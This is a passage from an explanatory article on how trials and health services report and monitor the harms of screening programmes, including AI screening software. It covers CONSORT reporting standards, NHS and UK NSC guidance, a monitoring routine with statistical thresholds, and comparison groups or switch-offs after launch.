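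Requiring a significant fall in total deaths would therefore rule out nearly every screening test, including good ones. It is better to judge the main benefit by deaths from the target disease and publish total deaths with a range, so that readers can see how large a hidden harm remains possible. Total deaths cannot replace the whole table, because incontinence, months of anxiety and most delays would not change them.

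### What reporting standards require

Medical journals expect trial reports to follow CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, changed 13 of its items and added three so that investigators report harms as fully as benefits. The main requirements for harms are to:

- define them in advance and state how and when the trial measured them;
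- explain how investigators identified any harms they had not planned to measure;
- give absolute numbers as well as relative risks, and report zeros;
- explain why any outcome is missing from the report and where to find the data.

Junqueira and colleagues advise against reporting only harms above a cut-off, such as 5% of participants. They add that any harm, "however minor", could matter when an intervention targets healthy people, because a small harm to many may outweigh a benefit to a few. They also discourage the word "safe", which can suggest that nobody was harmed.

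Timing matters as much as completeness. One of their examples is a blood-clotting disorder that appears 5 to 14 days after patients start the drug heparin. A trial that looked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery would probably have missed most cases, even if its report was very clear.

Checklists have changed practice only slowly. Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that reporting had improved only slightly since the previous version came out in 2004, with compliance with its individual items ranging from 9% to 69%. Screening guidelines have similar gaps. Axios' *Study finds gaps in reporting harms from U.S. cancer screenings* (2022) describes a comparison in which fewer than half of the guidelines for breast, lung and prostate screening mentioned minor and moderate harms such as bleeding or fainting.

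*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT for trials of AI. Investigators must state which version of the software they tested and how its output affected decisions. The only addition under the harms heading is the error analysis mentioned earlier, which investigators must describe or justify leaving out. The paper encourages investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients and stresses the need for surveillance after launch, but neither is a checklist item.

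Both extensions fit the 2010 version of the main checklist, which *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated. Investigators reporting an AI screening trial may therefore need to combine three documents. Even then, the harms items cover outcomes in the groups being compared, so a report could meet all of them without mentioning patients outside the trial who waited longer.

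Guidance written for screening services comes closer to addressing that problem. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) asked evaluators to measure false positives, referrals for further tests and the effect on staff workload. The guidance required data on interval cancers or longer-term outcomes if software found a different mix of cancers, such as more low-grade DCIS. It also warned that software is unlikely to be cost-effective if it increases recalls, which would count against a system like the Spanish one. A UK NSC position statement has since replaced this guidance.

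In May 2026, the committee set out principles for blood tests that look for many cancers. LabMedica's *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests* reports that these principles call for separate evidence for each intended use and attention to false positives and the burden of diagnostic tests. Where possible, trials should also report results for each type of cancer, so that a large benefit for one cancer does not hide the lack of benefit for several others.

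### A routine for monitoring

A trial tests one version of a programme in one place, and the programme or the place can later change. Liu and colleagues give the example of Epic's first sepsis model, which many hospitals had installed. An outside test found that it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital that tracked both numbers from the first week would not have had to wait for outside researchers to find the problem.

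This routine would suit most programmes:

| What to track | Broken down by | How often | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 people scored | Site, age, sex, ethnic group, software version | Weekly | System log |
| Waits for people who were never flagged, including those still waiting | Site and urgency | Weekly | Booking or dispatch records |
| False alarms per 1,000 and positive predictive value | Site, age, sex, ethnic group, software version | Monthly | Log linked to test results |
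| Follow-up procedures and complications | Site and age | Every three months | Hospital or insurance records |
| Missed cases, such as interval cancers | Site, age, software version | Yearly | Disease register |
| Serious distress | Flagged, unflagged and not yet invited | Yearly | Questionnaires sent to a sample |
| Emergency admissions and deaths from all causes | Offered and not offered the programme | Yearly | National registers |

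The breakdown by site matters because pooled figures can hide harm, as they did from the safety board of the kidney alert trial. Someone outside the programme team should hold the linked data and have the authority to order a pause. The supplier's contract should give the service access to every score, including those below the threshold, where the missed cases fall.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the software scores 2,000 people a week and normally flags 5.4% of them, the number of flags will fall between about 88 and 129 in 95% of weeks when nothing has changed. An analyst who investigates every count outside that range will get two or three false alarms a year for this one rate at one site. A wider range of 78 to 139 would cut this to about one in seven years but would miss small changes, so the analyst should also look at the trend over several months.

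The service should decide before launch what would make it change the threshold, for example if the positive predictive value stayed below 6% for three months. If managers react to one unusually bad month, the next month will probably look better whatever they do, and they will credit the new threshold. The service should first change the threshold at a few randomly chosen sites and keep logging which people the old one would have flagged. It should introduce software updates the same way. Under the interim NHS guidance, periodic updates, each evaluated first, were preferable to software that keeps learning and may drift.

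### Keeping harm measurable after launch

Some health authorities run a trial period before offering a programme to everyone. Scotland began an evaluation of newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, on 23 March 2026. It will initially last two years, according to the UK NSC's draft minutes. The committee's 2026 principles for multicancer tests also allow a phased, reversible introduction while trials collect data on deaths, with criteria for continuing or withdrawing set in advance.

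A service can also keep a small comparison group permanently. Suppose the outreach programme in the earlier example covers a million people but leaves out a random 10%. Within a year, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.15 percentage points in emergency admissions. Detecting the rise of 0.05 points in the example would take about seven years, or two and a half if the programme left out half the people. To measure delays, the service should leave out whole clinics instead of individuals, though this reduces precision further.

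Leaving people out of a programme to form a comparison group is easiest to justify while the benefit is uncertain, as it is for kidney injury alerts. If good evidence shows that the programme saves lives, keeping a permanent comparison group would lead to avoidable deaths, so the service could compare two thresholds or two versions of the software instead.

Another option is to switch the system off temporarily at randomly chosen sites. The switch-off should last long enough for the backlog to clear, which would take about four weeks in the earlier queue model. Chicago stopped using its gunshot detectors everywhere at once, so researchers had to compare very different areas. Switching them off two districts at a time, in random order, would have given much stronger evidence.

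A switch-off also requires enough staff to do the work without the software. The interim NHS guidance warned that replacing staff with AI could permanently reduce a service's capacity for that job, and it advised services to establish continuing effectiveness before moving staff to other tasks. If a breast screening service no longer has enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice, it cannot turn the software off for a month to see what changes.
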